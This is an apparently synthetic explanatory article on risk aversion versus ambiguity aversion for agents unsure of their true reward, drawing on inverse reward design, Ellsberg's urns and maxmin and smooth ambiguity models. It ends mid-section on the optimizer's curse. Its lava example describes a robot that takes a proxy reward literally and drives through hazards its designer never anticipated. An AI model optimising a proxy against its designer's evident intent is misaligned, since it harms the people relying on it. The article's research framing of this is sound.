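# Ambiguity aversion about which reward is true versus risk aversion about outcomes

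## Rewards as evidence of what a designer wants, and two kinds of uncertainty

Risk aversion is a dislike of spread in outcomes with known probabilities. Someone who takes 40 dollars for sure over a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing is risk averse. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. Economists and psychologists first described both attitudes in people, but the distinction also matters for the design of artificial agents, because an agent can be unsure both of how its actions will turn out and of what its designer wanted. An agent can be cautious about one of these and not the other, and it will act differently depending on which.

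### Agents, rewards and reward models

Much of the technical work on this problem comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts step by step in some environment and receives a number, the reward, at each step. The environment is always in some state. The agent picks an action, and the action and chance together determine the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward along one course of events, usually with later rewards counting for less:

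$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. One policy can produce many different returns by chance, and the standard aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

For a simple task, the designer can write the reward by hand, for example a bonus for reaching a target and a small penalty for every step on the grass. For tasks that are hard to capture in a formula, designers train a reward model instead. This is a function, often a neural network, that is fitted to data about what people want and then predicts the reward of new situations. The data may be demonstrations of a task or people's choices between two pieces of behaviour. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues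 (2025) used recorded behaviour paired with known rewards to train a network to infer the reward behind new behaviour.

The agent optimises a proxy reward, either written or trained, that stands in for the true reward the designer has in mind. Because the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models it as a random variable whose value the agent does not know, and treats the proxy as an approximation to it.

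### Inverse reward design

If the proxy is only an approximation, an agent can treat it as evidence of what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) develop this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* with an example. Alice, an engineer, is building a robot that must drive to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which Alice hadn't considered. Her reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that takes the reward literally will drive straight through it if that is the shortest way.

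The alternative is to infer what Alice probably wanted, given that she wrote this reward for an environment of grass and dirt. For that the robot needs a model of how designers come to write the rewards they write. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it produces truly good behaviour in the environment she was writing for:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

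- $\xi$ is a trajectory, one complete course of states and actions, and $\phi(\xi)$ is a list of its features, such as how many grass cells and dirt cells it crosses.
- $w^*$ holds the true weights on those features and $\tilde w$ the weights Alice wrote down, so that $w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)$ is the true reward of the trajectory.
- $\tilde M$ is the training environment, the one Alice had in mind.
- $\pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the probability that an agent with her proxy would follow trajectory $\xi$ there.
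- $\beta$ measures her skill. At $\beta = 0$ she writes proxies at random, and as $\beta$ grows she almost always writes one of the best available.

Bayes' rule then turns the model around. Write $\tilde\phi$ for the average features of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The probability that some weights $w$ are the true ones is

$$P(w = w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\; P(w)$$

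where $P(w)$ is the robot's prior and $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the top line over every proxy Alice could have written. Without that division, a hypothesis would gain credit just for making all proxies look good. The result is a reward posterior: a probability for each reward hypothesis, each candidate for the true reward. Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly is usually out of reach, since every term in the sum means solving a planning problem. One of the shortcuts Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use amounts to pretending that Alice gave $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces, and inferring her wishes from those.

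Suppose Alice can write only two proxies. One sends the robot on a detour over 10 dirt cells, and the other sends it on a shortcut over 2 dirt cells and 4 grass cells. She writes the detour proxy. If she minds grass (each dirt cell scores −0.1 and each grass cell −1), the detour scores −1 and the shortcut −4.2, so with $\beta = 1$ she would write the detour proxy with probability 0.96. If she doesn't mind grass (every cell scores −0.1), the detour scores −1 and the shortcut −0.6, so the probability is only 0.40. Starting from even odds, the robot should now assign a probability of about 71% to Alice minding grass.

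That hypothesis can be split into two versions, one with a penalty of 100 per lava cell and one with no lava penalty. Neither route touches lava, so both versions give the scores above and the same 0.96. The robot's relative odds on the two versions must therefore be the same after it sees the proxy as before. In the formula, every trajectory in the training environment has a lava count of zero, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in the numerator and in every term of $\tilde Z$. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, the posterior on the lava weight equals the prior. The proxy is no more evidence for its own implicit lava weight of zero than for a heavy penalty.

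Features that always occur together in training create a similar uncertainty about the true reward. In a variant of the same story, the robot has two terrain sensors whose readings always match in training. Alice's proxy relies on one of them, but a reward that relied on the other would have produced the same behaviour, so the robot can't infer which one she cares about. This matters only when the readings differ, as they do when one sensor registers lava as grass and the other registers it as the target.

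All this depends on the prior and on the model of the designer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use rewards that are linear in the features, and they acknowledge that the method will do badly if nothing in the prior comes close to the true reward. They also assume that Alice's errors are simple and have no systematic bias. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the linearity assumption and requires only a prior over rewards and a feasible way to approximate the posterior. The results still depend on the prior, which is the only source of information about the reward on the terrain Alice forgot.

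### Missing knowledge and chance

The robot's uncertainty about Alice's view of lava is epistemic: it comes from missing knowledge, and evidence can reduce it. Alice could settle it in one sentence. Now suppose the robot's wheels slip on wet grass in one crossing out of twenty. Even a robot that knows this rate exactly cannot say whether it will slip on the next crossing. That uncertainty is aleatoric. It comes from chance, and no further fact available to the robot removes it. (With good enough sensors some slips might become predictable, so the line depends partly on what the agent can observe.)

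More proxies are one form of evidence about the true reward. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward for each of several environments instead of one reward for all of them. The researchers treated each proxy as a separate observation of the same true reward and multiplied the likelihoods. A terrain missing from one environment may appear in another, so the set of rewards that fit everything the designer wrote tends to shrink, though extra proxies would not make the wheels any less likely to slip. Across a grid-world study and a robot-arm study, people needed on average 51.4% less time this way, and the resulting plans had 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible plan) in new environments.

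The two uncertainties can be modelled separately because they enter at different places. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the proxy and the environment are independent given the true reward, so the proxy gives information about the environment only through what it reveals about the designer's wishes. But both uncertainties affect the return, and an agent that considers only the return may have no reason to distinguish them.

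### Expected utility and risk aversion

The standard theory of choice under chance is expected utility. A lottery gives outcome $x_i$ with probability $p_i$, a utility function $u$ assigns each outcome a value, and the theory ranks lotteries by $\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$.

The shape of the utility function $u$ determines risk aversion. For example, $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$ is concave, meaning that it rises more and more slowly as $x$ grows. A coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing has an average payoff of 50 dollars and an expected utility of $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = 5$. A sure 25 dollars also has utility 5, so a person with this utility function values the toss at 25 dollars, its certainty equivalent, and would give up half the average payoff to avoid the risk. If $u$ were linear, the certainty equivalent would be the full 50 dollars.

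John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between lotteries satisfy a few consistency axioms behaves as if maximising the expectation of some such $u$. Their theorem also gives a way to find $u$. We set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and of the best to 1. The utility of any other outcome is the probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for sure and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Because these utilities come from choices between lotteries, they already reflect the person's attitude to chance.

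Most decisions, unlike the lotteries above, come without stated probabilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to these decisions. He showed that if a person's choices between actions satisfy his postulates, the person acts as if they had a utility function and definite probabilities of their own. On this view, not knowing the odds makes no special difference, because the person's own probabilities take the place of stated ones.

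### Ellsberg's bets

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two choices in which many people don't behave like this. One involves two urns of 100 balls each. Urn I holds red and black balls in a ratio you aren't told, and Urn II holds 50 of each. You win 100 dollars if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't care which colour they bet on within either urn, but for both red and black, they would rather bet on Urn II than on Urn I. If those choices reflected probabilities, red and black would both be more probable in Urn II than in Urn I. That is impossible, because the two probabilities add up to 1 in each urn.

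The other choice uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. The payoffs are in dollars.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| II | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| III | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| IV | 0 | 100 | 100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. If the utility of 100 dollars is 1 and the utility of nothing is 0, preferring I to II requires $p_{red} > p_{black}$. Preferring IV to III requires $p_{black} + p_{yellow} > p_{red} + p_{yellow}$, so $p_{black} > p_{red}$. No single set of probabilities satisfies both. Risk aversion can't explain these preferences either, because every bet pays either 100 dollars or nothing, so the curvature of $u$ between those amounts doesn't affect the choice.

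These people violate the postulate Savage called the sure-thing principle, which says that if two actions have the same payoff in some event, the choice between them should not depend on what that payoff is. Bets I and II both pay nothing on yellow, bets III and IV both pay 100 on yellow, and the two pairs are otherwise identical. The principle is intuitive because if yellow comes up, it makes no difference which bet in a pair you hold, so only red and black should count. But paying 100 on yellow also gives IV a known chance of winning, 60 in 90, while III's chance could be anything from 30 to 90 in 90.

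Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, by putting hypothetical questions to colleagues, though he could point to similar results from an almost identical experiment by the economist John Chipman. Later experimenters have mostly found the same majority preference. Ellsberg was more interested in what people choose on reflection. Paul Samuelson and Gerard Debreu kept to the axioms, while others broke them "cheerfully, even with gusto". Several people who had thought themselves committed to the axioms, including Savage, stood by choices that violated them even after considering the conflict. This is decent evidence that the preference isn't a careless mistake, but it doesn't settle whether the preference is a good one. Howard Raiffa thought people may just need more practice with the axioms, and a minority of Ellsberg's subjects consistently preferred the urn with the unknown mix.

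Ellsberg attributed these choices to ambiguity, which depends on the amount, quality and agreement of the information behind a probability estimate. Seeing a small sample from Urn I, such as two red balls and two black, made people somewhat less reluctant to bet on it, but most of the reluctance remained. Ellsberg's summary was that many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, without actually expecting the worst. Later theorists turned this into exact models of ambiguity aversion.

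An agent with a reward posterior is in much the same position as someone betting on Urn I. The mix in the urn corresponds to the true reward, which is fixed but unknown to the agent, and the draw corresponds to chance. Ellsberg held that ambiguity can remain even when someone has a probability for every possible mix, as the agent does. He allowed that a person can always assign such probabilities, but thought one could still ask how reliable they are. That seems a fair question for the lava weight, about which the agent has no evidence.

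### Planning with the average reward

Suppose the agent sets that question aside and does the obvious thing, which is to maximise expected return, averaging over both chance and its reward posterior. Schwarzer and colleagues prove what follows, adapting an earlier result that they credit to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who had derived probability distributions over rewards from an expert's actions. Let $\bar R(s)$ be the average of the reward in state $s$ over the posterior. Then for every policy

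$$\mathbb{E}_R\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(S_t)\Big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(S_t)\Big]$$

The outer expectation on the left is over reward hypotheses, and the others are over chance outcomes. The proof swaps the order of the two expectations, which is valid if returns are bounded, and then moves the expectation over rewards inside the sum. The best policy under the whole posterior is therefore the best policy for the average reward function.

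If one robot is certain that the reward for lava is −1 per cell, and another gives even odds to −21 and +19, the average is −1 for both. If they agree about everything else, they will take the same route. Both will cross the lava if it saves enough time, even though the second robot thinks there is an even chance that Alice would hate this. By the same calculation, a bettor who gives even weights to red and black should be indifferent between Ellsberg's two urns.

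Some reward models lose the spread across reward hypotheses before planning begins. Schwarzer and colleagues train theirs by squared error, which is minimised by predicting the average. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the model outputs $\bar R$, a single number per state that doesn't show where the hypotheses disagree.

The equivalence holds for an agent that will learn nothing more about the reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an agent whose designer reveals the true reward later, with probability $p$ at each step. Until then, they show, the agent should act as if its reward were

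$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_R[R(s)] + p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V^*_R(s)]$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$ under reward $R$ (the agent also discounts the future more heavily, by $(1-p)\gamma$). The last term picks the best plan for each hypothesis and only then averages, so disagreement between the hypotheses counts again, and the agent has a reason to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues compare it to a driver without a passenger, who waits wherever the likely passengers are easy to reach. There is no aversion to anything in this. The agent is still maximising an expectation, and as the revelation recedes into the future it goes back to planning with $\bar R$.

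If a robot won't learn the true reward before it acts and simply maximises expected reward, the spread of its posterior over rewards doesn't affect its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this wasted the uncertainty they had worked to obtain, so they had their robot plan against the worst of a sample of reward hypotheses. A year later, Ratner and colleagues used almost the same model of the designer but planned with the average reward because it was simple, noting that this disregards reward uncertainty. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan worked on both papers.

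## How the two attitudes are defined and where they choose differently

A robot that plans against the worst of its reward hypotheses is following a rule that economists had already studied. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler showed which preferences are equivalent to following this rule. The smooth ambiguity model, which came later, is milder and takes into account how probable each hypothesis is. Economists developed both models for unknown probabilities, but they also apply to unknown rewards.

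### Maxmin expected utility

In decision theory, an act is anything a person can choose whose result depends on facts the person doesn't know, such as a bet on the colour of a ball. Where expected utility theory uses a single probability distribution over those facts, maxmin expected utility uses a set $C$ of them and values an act $f$ at the lowest expected utility that any of them gives:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C}\, \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

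Suppose someone facing Ellsberg's urn with the unknown mix thinks the chance of red could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, a bet on either red or black is worth 0.25. A bet on the urn with the known mix is worth 0.5, so the model reproduces the preference Ellsberg found.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from axioms about preferences. The ordinary ones require that the person can rank all acts consistently and never ranks an act below one that it matches or beats whatever the facts are. The unusual ones concern coin tosses between acts. Under the standard independence axiom, someone who prefers $f$ to $g$ must also prefer a toss between $f$ and any third act $h$ to a toss between $g$ and $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when $h$ is constant, meaning its result doesn't depend on the unknown facts. They also add an axiom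 of uncertainty aversion, under which a toss between two acts must be at least as good as either if the person is indifferent between them.

The urn example shows why someone might want this. A person who tosses a fair coin and bets on red after heads and on black after tails wins with a probability of exactly one half, whatever the urn's mix. Each bet hedges the other, so the person can value the toss more than either bet alone, which full independence would rule out. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person satisfies their axioms exactly when the formula reproduces the person's choices for some utility function and some closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions. The choices also determine $C$, and under full independence $C$ contains only one distribution.

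None of these axioms looks extreme, but always judging by the worst distribution does. Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, concede that it can seem "almost paranoid". They reply that the rule is extreme if $C$ contains every distribution the evidence allows, but that the theorem infers $C$ from choices. Someone only slightly averse to ambiguity may choose as if $C$ were much smaller. The set then reflects both the person's knowledge and their caution, and the model cannot separate the two.

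As *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out, the rule also treats all the distributions in $C$ equally and ignores the rest. This is drastic for an agent with a reward posterior, because a hypothesis with a probability of 1% counts as much as one with 99% if both are in the set, and has no effect if it is left out.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, keep the probabilities. Their decision maker has a belief $\mu$ about which probability law $\pi$ is the true one, and values an act at

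$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\Big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]\big)\Big]$$

The inner average is the act's expected utility if the law $\pi$ is true. The increasing function $\varphi$ transforms each of these values, and the outer average weights the results by $\mu$. Suppose two laws are equally probable, and the act's expected utility is below a given level under one and above it by the same margin under the other. If $\varphi$ is concave, the first law lowers the total by more than the second raises it.

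The formula rests on three axioms. The first is that choices between lotteries with known odds follow expected utility, which yields $u$. The second is that bets on which law is true also follow expected utility, which yields $\mu$ and a separate utility function $v$. The third is that the person is indifferent between an act and a bet on the true law that pays, under each law, the act's certainty equivalent under that law. Together they imply $\varphi = v \circ u^{-1}$, so $\varphi$ converts a utility back into a sure amount and then applies $v$ to it. Therefore $\varphi$ is concave exactly when $v$ is more concave than $u$, that is, when the person dislikes uncertainty about the law more than uncertainty from chance.

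To show why someone might treat the two differently, Klibanoff and colleagues imagine a person who thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. This person regards the figure as "far less informed a guess" than a 20% chance in a lottery, and so acts more cautiously on it.

If $\varphi$ is linear, the person averages the laws into one and maximises expected utility under the average. Economists call this ambiguity neutrality. An agent that plans with the average reward $\bar R$ is ambiguity neutral and also risk neutral.

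### From unknown probabilities to unknown rewards

In Ellsberg's urn the unknown is how likely each colour is. For Alice's robot the unknown is how much Alice would like what happens. The same mathematics covers both if the description of the world includes her true reward. Each reward hypothesis $R$ then yields a probability law for the return $G$: the terrain and the wheels determine how likely each trajectory is, and $R$ determines what each trajectory is worth. The reward posterior takes the place of $\mu$. (*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies ambiguity aversion to agents that are instead unsure of the transition probabilities, which determine how their actions change the state.)

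The axioms involve bets on which law is true, so someone has to be able to settle such a bet. Klibanoff and colleagues accept that this may be impossible for a law itself, and allow observable events to stand in for it. Bets on which reward is true are harder to settle. Alice's own answer could settle one, but the robot won't learn that answer by looking at the lava.

The two attitudes now differ only in where the concave function goes:

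$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_R\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(G)\mid R\big]}_{\text{risk aversion}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_R\,\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}[G\mid R]\big)}_{\text{ambiguity aversion}}$$

The risk-averse agent on the left applies $u$ to every possible return before any averaging, so it dislikes a low return equally whether it came from bad luck or a mistaken view of Alice. The ambiguity-averse agent on the right averages over chance within each hypothesis before applying $\varphi$, so it dislikes only differences in expected return between hypotheses. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) classes maxmin and the smooth model together as rules that evaluate an act under each law before aggregating. Combining $u$ and $\varphi$ gives the general formula $\mathbb{E}_R\,\varphi(\mathbb{E}[u(G)\mid R])$.

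### The three-action example

Suppose the robot can take three routes and has two reward hypotheses, A and B, which it considers equally likely.

- The sure action is a dry road, with a return of 4 under both hypotheses.
- The gamble is a wet slope. Under both hypotheses the return is 10 if the wheels grip and 0 if they slip, with the odds of a fair coin.
- The disputed action is a lava field that the robot can certainly cross. The return is 10 under A, where Alice doesn't mind lava, and 0 under B, where she does.

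The gamble and the disputed action both give 10 or 0 with even odds overall, so an agent that looks only at the overall distribution of returns cannot tell them apart. The table gives each agent's certainty equivalents. An agent that is averse to risk or ambiguity has a square-root curve for it unless its row lists a different one.

| Attitude | Sure | Gamble | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $4$ | $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot0=5$ | $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot0=5$ |
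| Averse to ambiguity only | $(\tfrac12\sqrt4+\tfrac12\sqrt4)^2=4$ | $(\tfrac12\sqrt5+\tfrac12\sqrt5)^2=5$ | $(\tfrac12\sqrt{10}+\tfrac12\sqrt0)^2=2.5$ |
| Maxmin over A and B | $\min(4,4)=4$ | $\min(5,5)=5$ | $\min(10,0)=0$ |
| Averse to chance only | $\tfrac12\cdot4+\tfrac12\cdot4=4$ | $\tfrac12\cdot2.5+\tfrac12\cdot2.5=2.5$ | $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot0=5$ |
| Averse to all spread in the return | $(\sqrt4)^2=4$ | $(\tfrac12\sqrt{10}+\tfrac12\sqrt0)^2=2.5$ | $(\tfrac12\sqrt{10}+\tfrac12\sqrt0)^2=2.5$ |
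| Averse to chance, and more so to ambiguity ($u$ and $\varphi$ both square roots) | $4$ | $2.5$ | $(\tfrac12\sqrt[4]{10}+\tfrac12\sqrt[4]{0})^4\approx0.6$ |

An agent averse only to ambiguity takes the wet slope and ranks the lava field last. An agent averse only to chance takes the lava field and ranks the wet slope last. It calculates each option's certainty equivalent under each hypothesis, which is 2.5 for the slope under both, and takes a plain average over the hypotheses. An agent averse to all spread takes the dry road and is indifferent between the other two. "Be cautious" therefore supports three different first choices, depending on whether the caution is about ambiguity, chance or all spread.

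Economists' terms can be misleading here. In the smooth model, the agent averse to all spread counts as ambiguity neutral because it dislikes uncertainty about the reward exactly as much as chance. The agent averse only to chance counts as ambiguity loving because its $v$ is linear and its $u$ is a square root, so $\varphi(y) = y^2$, which is convex.

An engineer can easily build that last agent by accident. Expected shortfall, or CVaR, is a common measure of risk in finance that averages the results in a given fraction of the worst cases. If the engineer computes it for the worst half of cases under each hypothesis and then averages over the hypotheses, the gamble scores 0 under both and averages 0, while the disputed action scores 10 and 0 and averages 5. The robot would then cross the lava, even though the engineer meant to make it careful about everything. Van Oosten and Wang (2026),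 in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, prove that, in general, averaging the shortfalls of separate models makes an option look better as the models spread further apart, which is the opposite of ambiguity aversion.

The agents also value coin tosses differently. If a fourth route gives 0 under A and 10 under B, the robot can toss a coin between it and the lava field for an expected return of 5 under both hypotheses. For the agent averse only to ambiguity, the toss is worth 5, twice as much as either route alone. For the maxmin agent, the value rises from 0 to 5. The agent averse to all spread gains nothing, since it still faces 10 or 0 with even odds. The agent averse only to chance values the toss at half as much as either route alone, because the return now depends on chance under each hypothesis.

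### Degrees of ambiguity aversion

The square root is a fairly strong aversion. A convenient family of weaker and stronger ones is $\varphi(x) = -\tfrac1\alpha e^{-\alpha x}$, where $\alpha > 0$ measures the aversion. The certainty equivalent of the disputed action is then

$$-\frac1\alpha \ln\!\Big(\tfrac12 e^{-10\alpha} + \tfrac12\Big)$$

This is about 4.4 at $\alpha = 0.05$, so a mildly averse agent still prefers the lava field to the dry road. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it is 3.8, and the agent prefers the dry road. It is 0.7 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.07 at $\alpha = 10$, and it keeps falling toward the maxmin value of 0 as $\alpha$ grows.

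Klibanoff and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If $u$ and $\mu$ stay fixed while ambiguity aversion grows without bound, the agent eventually prefers whichever of two acts has the better worst case among the laws that $\mu$ does not rule out. At any finite level of aversion, probabilities still matter. If hypothesis B had a probability of only 1%, the disputed action would be worth 4.6 at $\alpha = 1$ instead of 0.7, and the robot would take it over the dry road. A maxmin agent would value it at 0 in both cases.

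Maxmin and a concave $\varphi$ also treat independent doubts differently. Suppose the robot thinks there is an even chance that Alice minds lava and, independently, an even chance that she minds moss. Crossing either terrain gives 10 if she doesn't mind it and 0 if she does. Tossing a coin to choose the terrain has an expected return of 10, 5, 5 or 0, depending on her views. The worst case is 0 with or without the toss, so the maxmin value stays at 0. With a square-root $\varphi$, the toss raises the value from 2.5 to about 3.6. In *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) compare the maxmin agent to an infinitely risk-averse investor who sees no point in diversifying.

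The two models represent greater ambiguity aversion differently. In the smooth model, the beliefs stay fixed and $\varphi$ becomes more concave. In the maxmin model, the set of beliefs grows. Whether an option is safe depends on which hypotheses are included, and *Playing it Safe* (2023) notes that a larger set may push the agent away from the safe option, because that option may be terrible under the new beliefs. Suppose we add a hypothesis C under which Alice hates the robot using the dry road, giving it a return of −5, and is content with the lava field, which returns 10. The dry road's worst case drops from 4 to −5 while the lava field's stays at 0, so a maxmin agent choosing between them now drives over the lava.

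### When the attitudes agree

If outcomes don't depend on chance, each action has one definite return under each hypothesis. The inner average is then just that return, so the risk-averse and ambiguity-averse formulas give the same number whenever $u$ and $\varphi$ are the same function. An agent averse only to chance behaves like a neutral one in this case.

If the hypotheses agree on the expected return of every action, $\varphi$ does not change how the actions are ranked, and the ambiguity-averse agent chooses as a neutral agent would. It can still choose differently from the risk-averse agent, as it does between the sure action and the gamble.

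All the attitudes accept an action if, under every hypothesis, it is at least as likely as any alternative to reach any given level of return. A higher expected return under every hypothesis is not enough. Under both A and B, the gamble has an expected return of 5 and the sure action 4, but a risk-averse agent still turns the gamble down.

For an agent that doesn't mind chance, though, that comparison is settled. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one act over another if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set. This unanimity rule ranks the gamble above the sure action but doesn't rank the disputed action against either of them. Those two unranked comparisons are the only ones in the example that ambiguity aversion can change.

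### A common scale

The table treats a return of 10 under A as equivalent to a return of 10 under B. In the economists' models this holds automatically, because one utility function applies under all the laws. But reward hypotheses are separate functions, each with its own zero point and unit. Adding 20 to every return under B wouldn't change which action is best if B is true. The sure action would then give 4 under A or 24 under B, the gamble an expected 5 or 25, and the disputed action 10 or 20. A maxmin agent would switch from the gamble to the disputed action, whose worst case of 10 would now be the highest, and so would an agent with a square-root $\varphi$.

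The neutral agent would not, because its averages all rise by 10. But its choice also depends on the units. Multiplying the returns under B by 10 changes the averages to 22, 27.5 and 5, which moves the disputed action from joint first to last.

Adding the same constant to returns under both hypotheses can also change which action the agent prefers. If the constant is 100, an agent with a square-root $\varphi$ values the disputed action at 104.9 and the sure action at 104, which reverses their original order. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only a linear or an exponential $\varphi$ preserves the ranking under all such shifts. This is a good reason to prefer the exponential form for rewards, where the common zero is often arbitrary. But someone still has to choose a common scale between hypotheses, and that choice can affect the agent's decisions as much as its attitude to ambiguity does.

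### Whether a posterior leaves any ambiguity

An agent with a reward posterior assigns a definite probability to every hypothesis, so one could object that it faces a two-stage lottery rather than ambiguity.

For maxmin, the objection is correct if the posterior is the only distribution in $C$, because the minimum then runs over a single item and the agent maximises expected return. To get the zero in the table, the agent has to discard the even odds and keep only the list of hypotheses. It can discard less information by keeping a range of posteriors. If the probability of B could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, the lowest expected return of the disputed action is $10 \times 0.4 = 4$, the same as the sure action. The disputed action becomes worse than the sure action if the range is wider and better if it is narrower. Van Oosten and Wang construct such ranges from a single posterior and a chosen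 degree of ambiguity aversion, and their ranges close as evidence accumulates.

Gilboa and Marinacci give a reason for using a range. Savage's axioms may be grounds for accepting that one should have probabilities, but the axioms don't determine which ones. Someone who picks a distribution arbitrarily can satisfy every axiom and still have no good reason to rely heavily on it. They cite Schmeidler's example of two coins, one extensively tested and one about which nobody knows anything. A Bayesian will probably assign 50% to heads for both, although for the second coin the figure reflects little more than ignorance. The weight on lava in the robot's posterior is like the 50% for the second coin, since it comes entirely from the prior.

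In the smooth model, the agent accepts the posterior but treats it differently from chance. Larry Epstein thought this was a mistake. *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) describes an urn with one red ball and two others, which are one blue and one green, both blue, or both green. A draw from a separate urn decides which. Suppose the agent considers the three cases equally likely. Blue then has an overall chance of one in three, the same as red, but with a square-root $\varphi$ the agent values a bet on blue as if it had a 22% chance of winning. Now suppose someone announces that the agent's probabilities are right. Epstein argues that nothing in the model changes, so the agent still values blue below red although the odds are now known. On this view, the model's aversion to ambiguity is partly a failure to multiply the probability of each case by the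 chance of drawing blue in that case.

In the version for rewards, Alice tossed a fair coin to decide whether to mind lava, and she told the robot so. Crossing the lava field is then a coin toss, like crossing the wet slope, so it would be strange to value one at 5 and the other at 2.5.

Klibanoff and colleagues argue in a 2012 reply to Epstein that he set the problem up wrongly, because the announcement is information and the model needs states that can represent it. In their version, the laws describe both draws together, and the agent is uncertain about what the separate urn contains. Once the agent knows the contents, only one law remains, so $\varphi$ has no effect and blue is worth the full one in three. Similarly, a robot that knows about Alice's coin should treat the coin as part of the law, and will value the lava field at 5.

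This rescues the model, but whoever builds the agent must decide which uncertainties belong inside the law and which belong to $\mu$, because the formula doesn't specify this. Van Oosten and Wang put both priors and posteriors in the second group. In a common reading of the smooth model, too, ambiguity is uncertainty about which law is correct, and a person can have it while holding definite beliefs. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give this reading an axiomatic basis for people who believe that data could reveal the true law. When the uncertainty is about rewards, that data would have to come from the designer.

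Miscalculation evidently isn't the whole explanation for people's ambiguity aversion. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, found a tight link between the two: subjects who correctly multiplied the odds in two-stage lotteries when those odds were known were also neutral about ambiguity. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, found a much weaker link. Almost a quarter of their subjects who handled the two-stage lotteries correctly were still not neutral about ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the pool. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most subjects, including policy makers, multiplied known odds correctly when the odds were simple, and that attitudes to ambiguity were more closely related to attitudes to two-stage uncertainty when the second stage was subjective.

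That makes ambiguity aversion about rewards defensible, but only where there is some reason to trust the posterior less than the known odds of a coin toss. There often is, because the prior may have been chosen for convenience and the model of the designer is an approximation. A range of posteriors can express this distrust, since it can be wide for lava and narrow for grass. A single $\varphi$ applied to the posterior penalizes a well-supported 50% as heavily as one that is only a guess, unless someone first moves the well-supported uncertainty inside the law by hand.

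## The case for averaging over rewards, and the optimizer's curse

Any reason the robot has to distrust its posterior is also a reason to change it. If it suspects that 50% is too high a probability that Alice doesn't mind lava, it should lower the figure. Once the figure reflects everything the robot knows, including how poor its evidence is, averaging over reward hypotheses is enough, and a separate aversion to ambiguity is unnecessary. This is the strongest argument for neutrality. Its best support is the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect that at first looks like a reason for pessimism.

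### Why the best-looking option disappoints

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) consider someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero for any given true value, the person should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate.

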